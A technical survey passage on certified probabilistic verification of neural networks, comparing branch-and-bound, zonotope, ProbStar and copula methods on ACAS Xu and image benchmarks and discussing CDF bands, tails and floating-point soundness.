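Basic branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine original ACAS Xu networks. The paper gives no bounds for those runs, although even an unfinished run has valid bounds. On the tanh versions, basic branch and bound reached the 30-minute limit on seven of nine networks. On one of the other two, it took 1,413 seconds, while the hull method took 68 seconds and left a slightly smaller gap. The comparison doesn't show how the hull method would perform against PV with PV's faster splitting rule. The two papers'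 violation rates aren't comparable because Li and colleagues use Gaussian inputs and describe a violation as "clear of conflict" having the lowest score, which would make it the chosen advisory.

The cutting rule includes a factor that favours cuts across long sides, so that hulls don't become too thin. Replacing the rule with plain longest-side splitting raised the average gap from 0.25 to 0.92 on the rocket lander and from 0.034 to 0.065 on ACAS Xu. The best results on ACAS Xu came from starting with longest-side splits and switching to the tree's cuts later. The mix of sampling methods made much less difference. The settings were chosen by trying 250 combinations on one of the ACAS Xu test networks and 300 on one of the rocket lander cases, so results on new networks may be somewhat worse without similar tuning.

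### BaB-prob: splitting on neuron signs

Splitting the input space into boxes is impractical for images. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs, so halving every side of a box once would create 2^784 boxes. Leading worst-case verifiers therefore split on neurons, with one branch where the neuron is active and another where it is inactive. Boetius and colleagues considered this promising for probabilities too, but noted that the resulting regions are not boxes and take a lot of computation to integrate over. Wang and Tsiotras built BaB-prob on this idea.

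In the distance network, two neurons can each be active or inactive, which gives four branches. Two of these have zero probability, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 have opposite signs unless both are zero. The network is affine in each of the other two branches, and the probability that an input falls in that branch and produces an output above 1/2 is 1/8. So three splits give the exact value F(1/2) = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A grid of boxes never gives the exact value, because the slanted boundary always cuts through some of the boxes.

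For larger networks, a branch fixes only some of the neurons, and BaB-prob encloses the rest with linear bounds. To bound the probability that the output is positive and the fixed neurons have the required signs, it replaces each condition with one on an affine function:

- For the lower bound, the lower linear bound on the output must be positive. The same goes for the lower bounds on the active neurons, except that they may also be zero, while the upper bounds on the inactive neurons must be negative.
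- For the upper bound, upper and lower linear bounds swap roles.

The lower bound counts only inputs that are certain to belong to the branch and give a positive output. The upper bound also counts inputs that might do both.

Once every neuron in a branch is stable or fixed, the branch's two bounds coincide. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so BaB-prob always finishes, and unlike PV it needs no exception for ties or atoms. In the worst case, it lists the activation regions one by one, as the exact computation of the output CDF does, but it is useful when it can stop long before that.

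How soon BaB-prob can stop depends on which neuron it splits next. Wang and Tsiotras define a neuron's uncertainty level as the probability that its linear bounds don't determine its sign, meaning that the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is nonnegative. One version of BaB-prob finishes each layer before moving to the next, so all neurons before the one it splits are settled, and that neuron's uncertainty level is always zero. The other version ranks neurons by a score, taken from worst-case verification, that estimates how much a split would tighten the output bound. It splits the highest-ranked neuron whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01.

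### Deterministic theory, sampled probabilities

The proofs that BaB-prob is sound and complete assume exact probability bounds for each branch. For Gaussian inputs, each bound is the probability that several correlated Gaussian variables all have given signs, which is slow to compute in high dimensions. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. The published verdicts therefore hold with statistical confidence rather than certainty, although the method itself is deterministic.

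They calculate the confidence with Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws can stray from its true value. If the estimated lower bound exceeds the required probability by a margin m, and N is the number of samples per branch, the confidence is at least

The formula is 1 − exp(−N·m² / (2V + 2m/3)), where V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all branches and p is a branch's lower bound.

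Suppose the required probability is 0.95. If a single branch provides the whole bound, an estimate of 0.953 gives a confidence above 99.99 percent, but an estimate of 0.951 gives only about 66 percent. If the bound comes from many small branches, their sampling errors accumulate, and the estimate has to exceed 0.95 by about 0.013 for the same confidence.

The confidence exceeded 1 − 10⁻⁴ in more than 99.5 percent of the problems that BaB-prob solved. When the confidence was lower, the program continued until it reached this level or time ran out. A verdict with lower confidence still counted as a success. The calculation slightly overstates the confidence because it uses the estimated values of p in V and doesn't account for the program rechecking its estimates after every split.

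### BaB-prob's results

Wang and Tsiotras first tested the verifiers on 60 small random networks, comparing each verdict with a precise sampling estimate. PV and both versions of BaB-prob were right every time. PROVEN reached a verdict in only nine cases, all of them correct.

The main experiments add Gaussian noise to an input and ask whether the correct class keeps a higher score than one randomly chosen rival with probability at least 0.95. Each method had 120 seconds per problem. The image tests used 30 inputs for each of 22 trained networks, ten for handwritten digits (MNIST) and twelve for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). A selection of the success rates, in percent:

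| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob by layer | BaB-prob by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 70 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 7 | 7 | 57 | 20 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 2 layers, 64 channels | 37 | 0 | 47 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 50 | 43 | 100 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 2 layers, 32 channels | 87 | 20 | 93 | 97 |
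| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers, 32 channels | 3 | 0 | 13 | 33 |

Splitting layer by layer worked better than splitting by score for fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer, splitting by score was usually better and needed up to a hundred times fewer splits.

PROVEN matched or beat PV on all 22 networks, even though it does no splitting and took at most 0.05 seconds on average. PROVEN can use a linear bound that is positive for most of the noise, whereas PV can count a box only after proving that the output is positive everywhere in it. With hundreds of inputs, PV can't make its boxes small enough in two minutes.

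The second set of tests adapted networks from the 2025 worst-case verification competition, VNN-COMP, by replacing the original input regions with Gaussian noise of a similar size. Wang and Tsiotras left out networks that were too large for their graphics card or had unsupported layers. The success rates are again in percent:

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob by layer | BaB-prob by score |
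|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2 | 92.5 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20.0 | 100 | 95.0 | 81.7 |
| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0 | 91.7 | 100 | 100 |
| SafeNLP (text) | 30 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Collins RUL | 400–800 | 91.9 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| CORA | 784–3,072 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 58.9 | 34.4 |
| ReluSplitter, MNIST | 784 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 100 | 96.2 |
| ReluSplitter, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
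| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49.0 | 7.0 | 52.0 | 57.0 |

On ACAS Xu, PV solved almost twice as many problems as BaB-prob and took 15 seconds on average instead of more than a minute. Each network has only five inputs, so a moderate number of boxes covers the input space well, but it has 300 hidden neurons to split on. The number of inputs doesn't explain everything, though. BaB-prob solved all of the Cersyve problems, which also have at most five inputs, while PV missed about 8 percent.

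## Can probability bounds be carried through the network layer by layer?

Probability bounds can be carried through the network by starting from a simple description of the input distribution and updating it at every layer. The final description gives a band around the output CDF at all thresholds, whereas input splitting and neuron splitting bound the CDF at one threshold at a time. The band is certified if each update allows for every distribution that fits the current description. It is wider than necessary if the starting description is coarse, if an activation makes the sets in the description too large, or if the description omits dependence between neurons.

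### Probability boxes and weighted intervals

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of CDFs, one below the other, that represents all distributions whose CDF lies between them. A valid p-box at the output is a certified band for the output CDF. A p-box at the input can represent uncertainty about the input distribution, for example Gaussian noise whose mean is somewhere between 0 and 1. The resulting bounds hold for every distribution in the input p-box.

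Calculating with curves is difficult, so *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) replaces them with step functions. This turns a p-box into a Dempster–Shafer structure, a finite list of sets that each have a share of the probability. The structure specifies how much probability belongs to each set, but not how it is distributed within the set.

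The one-neuron network ReLU(2x − 1), with x uniform between 0 and 1, shows how such a list passes through a layer. We divide the input range into three intervals and apply each operation to their endpoints:

| Share | x | 2x − 1 | ReLU(2x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 | −1 to −1/3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | −1/3 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |

The lower curve L(y) is the total share of the intervals that lie entirely at or below y. The upper curve U(y) is the total share of the intervals that start at or below y. At y = 0, the bounds are 1/3 and 2/3, and the true value is 1/2. At y = 1/2, the bounds are 2/3 and 1, and the true value is 3/4. With N equal intervals, the band is never wider than 1/N, even at the atom at zero, so the bounds are loose only because the input is divided coarsely.

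### Neurons that share their inputs

With more than one neuron, dependence becomes a problem. Take the distance network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) with independent uniform inputs, and divide each input into the same three intervals. The nine combinations have a share of 1/9 each, and the first neuron's output has the following structure:

| Share | x1 − x2 | First neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
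| 3/9 | at most 0 | 0 |
| 3/9 | −1/3 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 |
| 2/9 | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| 1/9 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |

By symmetry, the second neuron has the same list. If we added the two outputs as though they were independent, both would be zero with probability at least 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9, so F(0) would be at least 1/9. But F(0) is zero, so this bound is wrong.

A sound method that has only the two lists must allow for any dependence between the neurons' outputs. If two events have probabilities a and b, both happen with probability at least a + b − 1. Each neuron's output is at most 1/3 with probability at least 6/9, so both are at most 1/3 with probability at least 3/9. This gives a lower bound of 1/3 on F(2/3), whose true value is 8/9.

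Using more intervals tightens the bounds on F(2/3) only up to a point. Even if we knew each neuron's distribution exactly, we could only prove that F(2/3) lies between 5/9 and 17/18, because each of these values occurs under some form of dependence between the neurons. Finer intervals do not narrow the output range, which still extends up to 2, as with interval bound propagation.

### Zonotopes

Goubault and Putot track dependence between neurons with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables ε1, ε2, …, each ranging from −1 to 1. Neurons that depend on the same inputs use the same variables, so their common parts can cancel. An affine layer changes only the constants and weights, so it introduces no error.

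For an unstable neuron, the method encloses the ReLU between two lines, as CROWN does, except that the lines are always parallel. If the pre-activation z ranges from l to u, the slope is λ = u/(u − l), and the output becomes

λz − λl/2 − (λl/2) · ε_new,

where ε_new is an additional variable that covers the gap between the lines.

For example, let both inputs of the distance network lie between 0 and 1/3, so that x1 = (1 + ε1)/6 and x2 = (1 + ε2)/6. Both pre-activations range from −1/3 to 1/3, and the slope is 1/2. The neurons become

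- first: (ε1 − ε2)/12 + 1/12 + ε3/12
- second: (ε2 − ε1)/12 + 1/12 + ε4/12

ε1 and ε2 cancel in the sum, leaving 1/6 + (ε3 + ε4)/12. This ranges from 0 to 1/3, which is the true range. Plain intervals would give 0 to 2/3.

There are two ways to combine zonotopes with probabilities. The first is to use a single zonotope for the whole input box and attach the input distribution to ε1 and ε2. This fails on the distance network because ε1 and ε2 cancel, which removes the input distribution from the result. We then know only that the output lies between 0 and 1.

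The second way, the zonotopic Dempster–Shafer structure, builds a separate zonotope for every combination of input intervals and gives it that combination's share. For the nine squares, the output ranges are 0 to 1/3 with share 3/9, 0 to 2/3 with share 4/9, and 1/3 to 1 with share 2/9. This proves that F(2/3) is at least 7/9, compared with 1/3 before. The approach resembles input splitting on a fixed grid, but it keeps every output range, so it bounds the whole CDF at once.

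Goubault and Putot compare these versions on a network with two inputs, one uniform between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1. One of its outputs is ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2). This output is at least 2 exactly when x1 is at least 1, apart from cases with zero probability, so the true probability is 1/4. Their bounds on it are:

| Intervals per input | Plain intervals | One zonotope | One zonotope per combination |
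|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0 to 0.76 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0 to 0.751 | 0.25 to 0.251 |

Only the last version approaches the true value, but it has to process every combination of intervals. Two inputs with 1,000 intervals each give a million combinations, which took only 3 seconds. For the five inputs of the ACAS Xu networks, Goubault and Putot used between 5 and 80 intervals per input, giving 600,000 zonotopes. They chose these numbers by hand, but also tried a simple algorithm that refines the inputs to which the result is most sensitive. On one network, the algorithm took 112 seconds and bounded the violation probability by 2.8 percent, while the manual choice gave 2.0 percent in 46 seconds.

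### ProbStar: exact sets with a Gaussian attached

ProbStar describes the sets exactly but requires Gaussian inputs, usually truncated to a box. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar by a centre c, a matrix V, linear constraints Cα ≤ d, and a Gaussian distribution for the variables α. The set consists of all points c + Vα where α satisfies the constraints, and its probability is P(Cα ≤ d).

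An affine layer changes only c and V. At a ReLU that can be active or inactive, the set splits in two, and each half gets one more constraint. The Gaussian distribution of α stays the same throughout. For the distance network with standard normal inputs, ignoring the cut-off, this gives two sets, one with α1 ≥ α2 and output α1 − α2, the other with α2 ≥ α1 and output α2 − α1. The part of each set where the output is at most 1/2 has probability 0.138, so F(1/2) is about 0.276, as in the earlier calculation with activation patterns. Dependence and relaxation do not widen the bounds, but the method can produce a huge number of sets, and it works only for piecewise linear activations.

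*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) describes the tool that implements ProbStar and its two modes. The exact mode follows every set to the output and returns a single violation probability. The approximate mode discards intermediate sets whose probability is below a threshold and returns a lower and an upper bound, since the discarded inputs might all satisfy the property or all violate it. For network N1,6 of ACAS Xu, the exact mode produced 376,352 output sets in 1,287 seconds and found a violation probability of about 0.001 percent. With a threshold of 0.00001, the approximate mode produced 4,874 sets in 228 seconds, but its upper bound was 5.4 percent because the small probabilities of many discarded sets added up.

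The table compares both modes with the zonotopic method, using figures from Goubault and Putot. The rule is again that "clear of conflict" must not get the worst score, and the numbers are violation probabilities:

| Network | Zonotopes | ProbStar, approximate | ProbStar, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1,6 | 0% to 2.0% (46 s) | 0.0003% to 5.3% (207 s) | 0.002% (1,424 s) |
| N2,2 | 0.4% to 8.1% (48 s) | 1.9% to 9.4% (299 s) | 3.5% (2,103 s) |
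| N3,1 | 1.6% to 8.8% (44 s) | 3.0% to 7.3% (203 s) | 4.5% (1,086 s) |
| N3,7 | 0.006% to 13.6% (44 s) | 0.2% to 7.5% (331 s) | 0.4% (2,598 s) |

Of the nine networks tested for this rule, zonotopes gave the narrower interval on three and ProbStar's approximate mode on six. ProbStar had the better lower bound on all nine. On the rocket lander, zonotopes gave the narrower interval in all four cases. Zonotopes were also faster in every test, even though ProbStar's times, which Goubault and Putot took from its original paper, were measured on a somewhat stronger computer using several processor cores.

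### Are ProbStar's probabilities certified?

Even when the sets are exact, ProbStar calculates their probabilities numerically, without a proved error bound. It does this because these probabilities, like those of activation patterns, usually have no closed form.

For network N1,7, ProbStar's approximate mode returns an upper bound below the true probability of violating a second rule. This rule forbids the advisory "clear of conflict", and every input in the test region violates it, so the violation probability equals the probability of the region. The region extends three standard deviations to each side in all five inputs, so its probability is 0.9973⁵, or about 0.9866. In the StarV paper, ProbStar's exact mode returns this value, but the approximate mode returns bounds of 0.9850 and 0.9853.

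The result for N1,6 is also doubtful. In the same comparison, Tran and colleagues drew ten million random inputs and estimated a violation probability of 0.00004 percent, which corresponds to four violations. If ProbStar's exact result were correct, there should have been about 90. Either the two calculations used different settings or small numerical errors accumulated over the 80,621 output sets that violate the rule.

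ProbStar's results are therefore better read as estimates. This also makes it harder to justify combining its upper bounds with the lower bounds from Li and colleagues' hull method, because the combination is valid only if both are sound. The zonotopic method avoids the problem because it computes its shares from one-dimensional probabilities and multiplication, though ordinary rounding errors remain.

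In the 2025 slides, Tran extends ProbStar to conditions over time. One example estimates the probability that a car with adaptive cruise control gets too close to the car ahead within T steps and then stays too close for five more steps. Increasing T can't lower this probability, but the reported value falls from about 1.9 percent for T = 20 to about 1.2 percent for T = 30, which can't be right if both runs started from the same conditions.

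### When the inputs depend on each other

The zonotopic method multiplies the shares of the input intervals, so it needs independent inputs. Dependence can change the output distribution a lot. For the distance network, F(2/3) is 8/9 if the inputs are uniform and independent. If they are uniform but dependent, F(2/3) can be 1, when the inputs are always equal, or close to 1/3, when low values of one occur with high values of the other.

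A copula describes the dependence between variables separately from their individual distributions. By Sklar's theorem, we can write the joint CDF of several variables as C(F1(x1), …, Fn(xn)), where F1, …, Fn are their individual CDFs and C is the copula. For independent inputs, C is the product of its arguments. In *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda use a known copula to calculate the probability assigned to each combination of input intervals. They then record the interval that each combination reaches at every neuron, which preserves the dependence the network creates.

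On the two-input example with the true value of 1/4, this narrows the plain-interval bounds from 0.05–0.52 to 0.23–0.27 with 100 intervals per input. The zonotopic bounds of 0.25–0.26 are still tighter. Large sets loosen the copula version's bounds more, because intervals can't represent slanted shapes, and this loss grows with network depth. ReLU loosens the bounds further because it maps all negative values to zero, where the copula is no longer unique, so the method has to merge intervals around zero. With Gaussian inputs and only ten intervals, the copula version gave bounds of 0 and 0.98, much worse than the 0 and 0.27 obtained without the copula.

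Its advantage is that it also handles other increasing activations, such as sigmoid and tanh. Goubault and colleagues applied it to sigmoid networks with one to eight layers that imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System.

The newest version also allows for uncertainty about the dependence. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) replaces each share with a range and the copula with a lower and an upper envelope. The ranges constrain each other because the shares must add up to 1. For example, if there are only two intervals, the first with a share between 0.4 and 0.9 and the second with a share between 0.3 and 0.5, then the first share must be between 0.5 and 0.7.

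The final bounds hold for every input distribution and every form of dependence within these limits. However, Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, and the amount of computation grows exponentially because an affine layer creates a new interval for every combination of incoming intervals. Ten neurons with three intervals each produce 59,049 intervals for each neuron in the next layer, and a second such layer would need about 5 · 10⁴⁷. Any practical version would have to merge intervals, which would widen the band.

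### Gaussian mixtures with a proved distance

We can also replace the distribution after each layer with a simpler one and bound the error. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) does this for networks with random weights. It approximates each layer's output distribution with a mixture of Gaussian processes, which are Gaussian distributions over functions, and bounds the error in Wasserstein distance.

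For fixed weights and random inputs, we can bound the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution and an approximation layer by layer. In its simplest form, this distance is the smallest average distance we have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a single output, it equals the area between the two CDFs. An affine layer multiplies the distance by at most the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector, and ReLU never increases it. At each layer, we approximate the distribution again and add the error of that approximation to the bound. Large weights and many layers can make the total bound loose.

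A small Wasserstein distance means that the two distributions have almost the same mean, but the approximate CDF can still be far from F at a single point. Suppose the true output always equals 0.50 and the approximation always equals 0.51. The distance is only 0.01, but at y = 0.505 the true CDF is 1 and the approximate one is 0.

We can still get a certified band if the approximation has a density that never exceeds some number M. Let G be its CDF, and suppose F exceeds G by h at some point. To the right of that point, F can't fall and G can't rise faster than M, so the area between them is at least that of a triangle with height h and base h/M. The same argument works to the left if F is below G. If the Wasserstein distance is at most δ, then h²/(2M) ≤ δ, and therefore

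G(y) − √(2Mδ) ≤ F(y) ≤ G(y) + √(2Mδ) for every y.

For a mixture of Gaussians, M is easy to bound from the weights and variances, but the square root makes the band wide. For example, the distance network's output under uniform inputs is about 0.04 in Wasserstein distance from the Gaussian with the same mean and variance, whose density peaks at about 1.69. The formula then guarantees only that the two CDFs differ by at most 0.37, although their largest actual difference is about 0.08. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.01 with the same M, we would need a Wasserstein distance of about 0.00003.

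## What does a certified band guarantee across the output range?

A certified band bounds the output CDF F at every y at once. A user can check any number of thresholds, including ones chosen after seeing the band, without weakening the guarantee.

Bounds from random samples need a correction to hold at every point at once. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) builds a band from confidence intervals at several points, and the failure probabilities of these intervals must add up to no more than that of the whole band. With 100 points and a total of 1 percent, each interval can have a failure probability of at most 0.01 percent on average. Certified bounds can't fail by chance, so they don't need this correction.

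### From grid points to the whole curve

A program evaluates L and U at finitely many outputs, but F never decreases, so these values also bound F in between. If y lies between the neighbouring grid points y₁ and y₂, then

L(y₁) ≤ F(y₁) ≤ F(y) ≤ F(y₂) ≤ U(y₂).

For each y, Chandak and colleagues use the largest lower bound among the grid points up to y and the smallest upper bound among those from y onwards. This helps when a computed lower bound is smaller than one at a smaller grid point, which can happen if φ_low is negative somewhere.

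For example, take the distance network |x1 − x2| with uniform inputs and divide the unit square into 8 × 8 cells. Linear bound propagation gives the exact output range on each cell. L(y) is the share of cells whose outputs are all at most y, and U(y) also includes the undecided cells. The table rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the rounded bounds remain valid:

| y | L(y) | F(y) | U(y) |
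|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.234 | 0.344 |
| 0.25 | 0.343 | 0.438 | 0.532 |
| 0.375 | 0.531 | 0.609 | 0.688 |
| 0.5 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| 0.625 | 0.812 | 0.859 | 0.907 |
| 0.75 | 0.906 | 0.938 | 0.969 |
| 0.875 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At y = 0.6, the neighbouring grid points are 0.5 and 0.625, so F(0.6) lies between 0.687 and 0.907. The true value is 0.84.

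Between grid points, the band is wider by the amount F rises from one point to the next, so a coarse grid can make the band wide even when the bounds at the grid points are tight. Kofnov and colleagues used 20 grid points in their diabetes experiment, and the two curves were 0.013 apart on average. If the grid covers the whole output range, F rises from 0 to 1 over 19 steps, so it must rise by at least 0.05 in one of them. With the 8,000 points they used for their other datasets, the average rise per step is about 0.0001.

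### Tails, quantiles and the mean

The probability of an output above y is 1 − F(y), so it lies between 1 − U(y) and 1 − L(y). The probability of an output above a and at most b is F(b) − F(a), which lies between L(b) − U(a) and U(b) − L(a).

The p-quantile is the smallest y with F(y) ≥ p, and the median is the case p = 0.5. Reading the band horizontally at height p shows that the quantile is at least the smallest y with U(y) ≥ p and at most the smallest y with L(y) ≥ p. Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues (2016), in *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes*, prove that these bounds hold for all quantiles exactly when the original band holds for all y, even if the distribution has atoms.

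The mean follows from the area under F. Suppose all outputs lie between a and b. The distance from an output f(x) up to b is the length of the part of [a, b] where y is at least f(x). Averaged over the random inputs, this distance is the integral of F, because F(y) is the probability that f(X) ≤ y. Therefore

mean = b − ∫ F(y) dy, with the integral from a to b.

Replacing F with U gives a lower bound on the mean, and replacing it with L gives an upper bound. The two bounds differ by the area between L and U. If the band has the same width w everywhere, this area is w · (b − a).

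The table above gives the following bounds:

| Quantity | Bounds | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an output above 0.75 | 0.031 to 0.094 | 0.063 |
| Probability of an output between 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.155 to 0.470 | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.293 |
| 90 percent quantile | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.684 |
| Mean | 0.218 to 0.454 | 0.333 |
| Average of the largest 10 percent of outputs | 0.655 to 0.908 | 0.789 |

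The last row averages the bounds on all quantiles above 90 percent. Risk analysts call an average over the worst outcomes like this the conditional value at risk. For other quantities, such as the variance, Chandak and colleagues search for the CDFs inside the band that give the largest and smallest values. All these bounds hold simultaneously because they follow from the same band.

### Why the curves may not reach 0 and 1

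L can't rise above the integral of φ_low, which was only 0.815 in the earlier example of a tanh neuron with a restricted normal input. U has a similar limit at the other end of the output range if we compute it as 1 minus a lower bound on the probability of outputs above y. It then can't fall below 1 minus the integral of φ_low.

If interval bound propagation proves that all outputs lie between a and b, we can tighten the band on the CDF by setting its upper bound U to 0 below a and its lower bound L to 1 from b onwards.

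If L stays low throughout the output range, it cannot bound high quantiles well. When L never reaches p, Chernozhukov and colleagues use the top of the range as the upper bound on the p-quantile. For the tanh neuron, the 90 percent quantile is then at most 0.964, the largest possible output. The alternative lower curve from the same example reaches 0.946 at y = 0.95, which lowers the bound to 0.95.

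### Rare events

A band 0.01 wide gives little information about an event with a probability of one in a million. Suppose F(y) is 0.999999 and L(y) is 0.99. The band then guarantees only that the probability of an output above y is at most 1 percent, which is ten thousand times the true value. The lower bound on this probability may well be zero. For the upper bound to be useful, L would have to be within about a millionth of F at that y.

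The band can be much narrower in the tails than elsewhere. Kofnov and colleagues report very tight bounds where F is flat. This fits the earlier width inequality, because few outputs lie close to y in a thin tail. The alternative lower curve is better there because it accumulates the density error only over inputs with f_up(x) > y, whereas the original L accumulates it over almost the whole box. Even so, the smallest average width in their experiments was 0.00008, which is 80 times a probability of one in a million.

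The distance network exceeds 0.999 with a probability of exactly one in a million. With the 64 cells, we can prove only that this probability is at most 2/64, or about 3 percent. A uniform grid of a million cells lowers the bound to two in a million. Splitting only the undecided cells takes far less work. If we start with four cells and halve the sides of the undecided ones eight times, we check 68 cells in total and get a bound below eight in a million. For a rare event with a known threshold, a verifier aimed at that threshold is therefore better than a band with the same resolution everywhere.

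### If the input distribution is wrong

The band holds for the input density φ that we assume. For uniform inputs, the 64 cells bound F(0.5) between 0.687 and 0.813. If large inputs are more likely, with density 4·x1·x2, the true value is 0.854, which lies outside the band. A finer grid would only narrow the band around the value for uniform inputs.

If we know how far φ can be from the true density ψ, we can widen the band. For every y, the two output CDFs differ by at most

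½ ∫ |φ(x) − ψ(x)| dx,

which is the total variation distance between the input distributions. For example, suppose 1 percent of the inputs come from a faulty sensor about which we know nothing, and the rest follow φ. Then the true value lies between 0.99·L(y) and 0.99·U(y) + 0.01. This hardly affects the median, but it makes any claim about a one-in-a-million output worthless.

People often estimate φ from data. In the diabetes experiment, for example, the standard deviation of the noise came from 73 test cases. The band doesn't account for errors in such an estimate. Probability boxes can include some of this uncertainty, but they make the band wider.

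### Cutting off unbounded inputs

Gaussian inputs can take any value, but the method needs a box. Let δ be the probability that the input falls outside the box. If we keep the density inside the box as it is, the computed curves bound the probability that the input is in the box and the output is at most y. The inputs outside might all give outputs of at most y, or none of them might. Hence

L(y) ≤ F(y) ≤ U(y) + δ.

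If we instead rescale the density to integrate to 1 over the box, the curves L and U bound the CDF given that the input is inside the box. The band for F then runs from (1 − δ)·L(y) to (1 − δ)·U(y) + δ. Without one of these corrections, the guarantee covers only inputs inside the box. Kofnov and colleagues state their guarantee in this restricted form.

For five independent Gaussian inputs, δ is about 0.013 if the box extends three standard deviations to each side, 3 × 10⁻⁴ for four, 3 × 10⁻⁶ for five and 10⁻⁸ for six. But a larger box widens the range of values entering each neuron, so the bounds on a tanh network need more segments.

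The hull method of Li and colleagues leaves the inputs outside its search region undecided, which has the same effect as adding δ to the upper bound.

The probability that the input falls outside the box seems to matter in their results. None of their lower bounds for the ACAS Xu networks exceeds 0.9865, just below the 0.9866 probability that five inputs all fall within three standard deviations of their means. They probably used a box of that size instead of the larger region they suggest. For one of the tanh networks, the bounds are 0.9865 and 1.0000, and the probability outside such a box would explain almost the whole gap. Enlarging the box can reduce that part of the gap, but splitting the hulls further can't.

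### Rounding errors

Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding matters both in calculating the bounds and in the deployed network.

The usual remedy for the first is directed rounding, which rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up after each operation. Tsao and Talbot use it in JET, a solver they present in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. They tested JET on nine problems from the 2025 worst-case verification competition and switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that other tools run first. Two established verifiers, the CPU version of α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT, each certified two problems as safe even though counterexamples exist. JET made no errors, but it solved only two of the nine problems within five minutes.

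For a certified band, errors in the vertices of the activation regions and in the integrals over them are harder to control than errors in the final addition. In double precision, adding a million positive terms causes a relative error of at most about 10⁻¹⁰, so a tiny margin is enough to cover it.

The second problem is that the deployed network doesn't compute f exactly. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, calculated from left to right, gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues used such sums to build their deceptive networks. They also prove that even interval arithmetic with directed rounding can give bounds that exclude the deployed network's output if that network adds the terms in a different order.

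Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave an early demonstration that floating-point error can invalidate a certificate for an ordinary trained network. They changed the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just certify it, then searched for a nearby image that the real program classified differently. They found such pairs for several standard ways of computing the same network.

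Murray tested a certifier with a formally verified implementation that computes in exact arithmetic. For normally trained networks in single precision, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of about two millionths or smaller. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. But 24 of the 9,549 certified test images then had a counterexample within the standard perturbation size.

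Small rounding errors are less of a threat to a probability than to a worst-case claim. A single input can refute a robustness certificate, whereas F changes only if a noticeable share of the outputs crosses y. Suppose rounding changes the output by at most ρ for every input in the box. Then the CDF of the deployed network at y lies between

L(y − ρ) and U(y + ρ).

The output density of the distance network never exceeds 2, so an error of one millionth changes F by at most two millionths. Such an error can change F by a large amount at an atom, or in a network like Murray's altered classifier, where ρ is large.

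To use this formula, we need a proved value for ρ. Murray derives bounds of this kind for all inputs within a given distance of a test point. A ball that contains the whole input box would give the ρ we need, though it might be large. The theory covers ReLU networks but not tanh or sigmoid networks, because computing tanh or sigmoid introduces additional rounding errors.

### Several outputs and class probabilities

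For a network with m outputs, the joint CDF is the probability that every output is at or below its own threshold:

F(y1, …, ym) = P(f1(X) ≤ y1, …, fm(X) ≤ ym).

Theorem 3.8 also covers this case. For non-ReLU networks, the bounding networks bound the joint CDF in the same way as for a single output.

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the probability of a class depends on how the scores compare. Separate bands for each score can't determine that probability. Suppose two scores are both uniform between 0 and 1. If they are independent, the first is higher with probability 1/2. If the second equals the first minus 0.1, with 1 added when the result is negative, the first is higher with probability 0.9. Each score has the same CDF in both cases.

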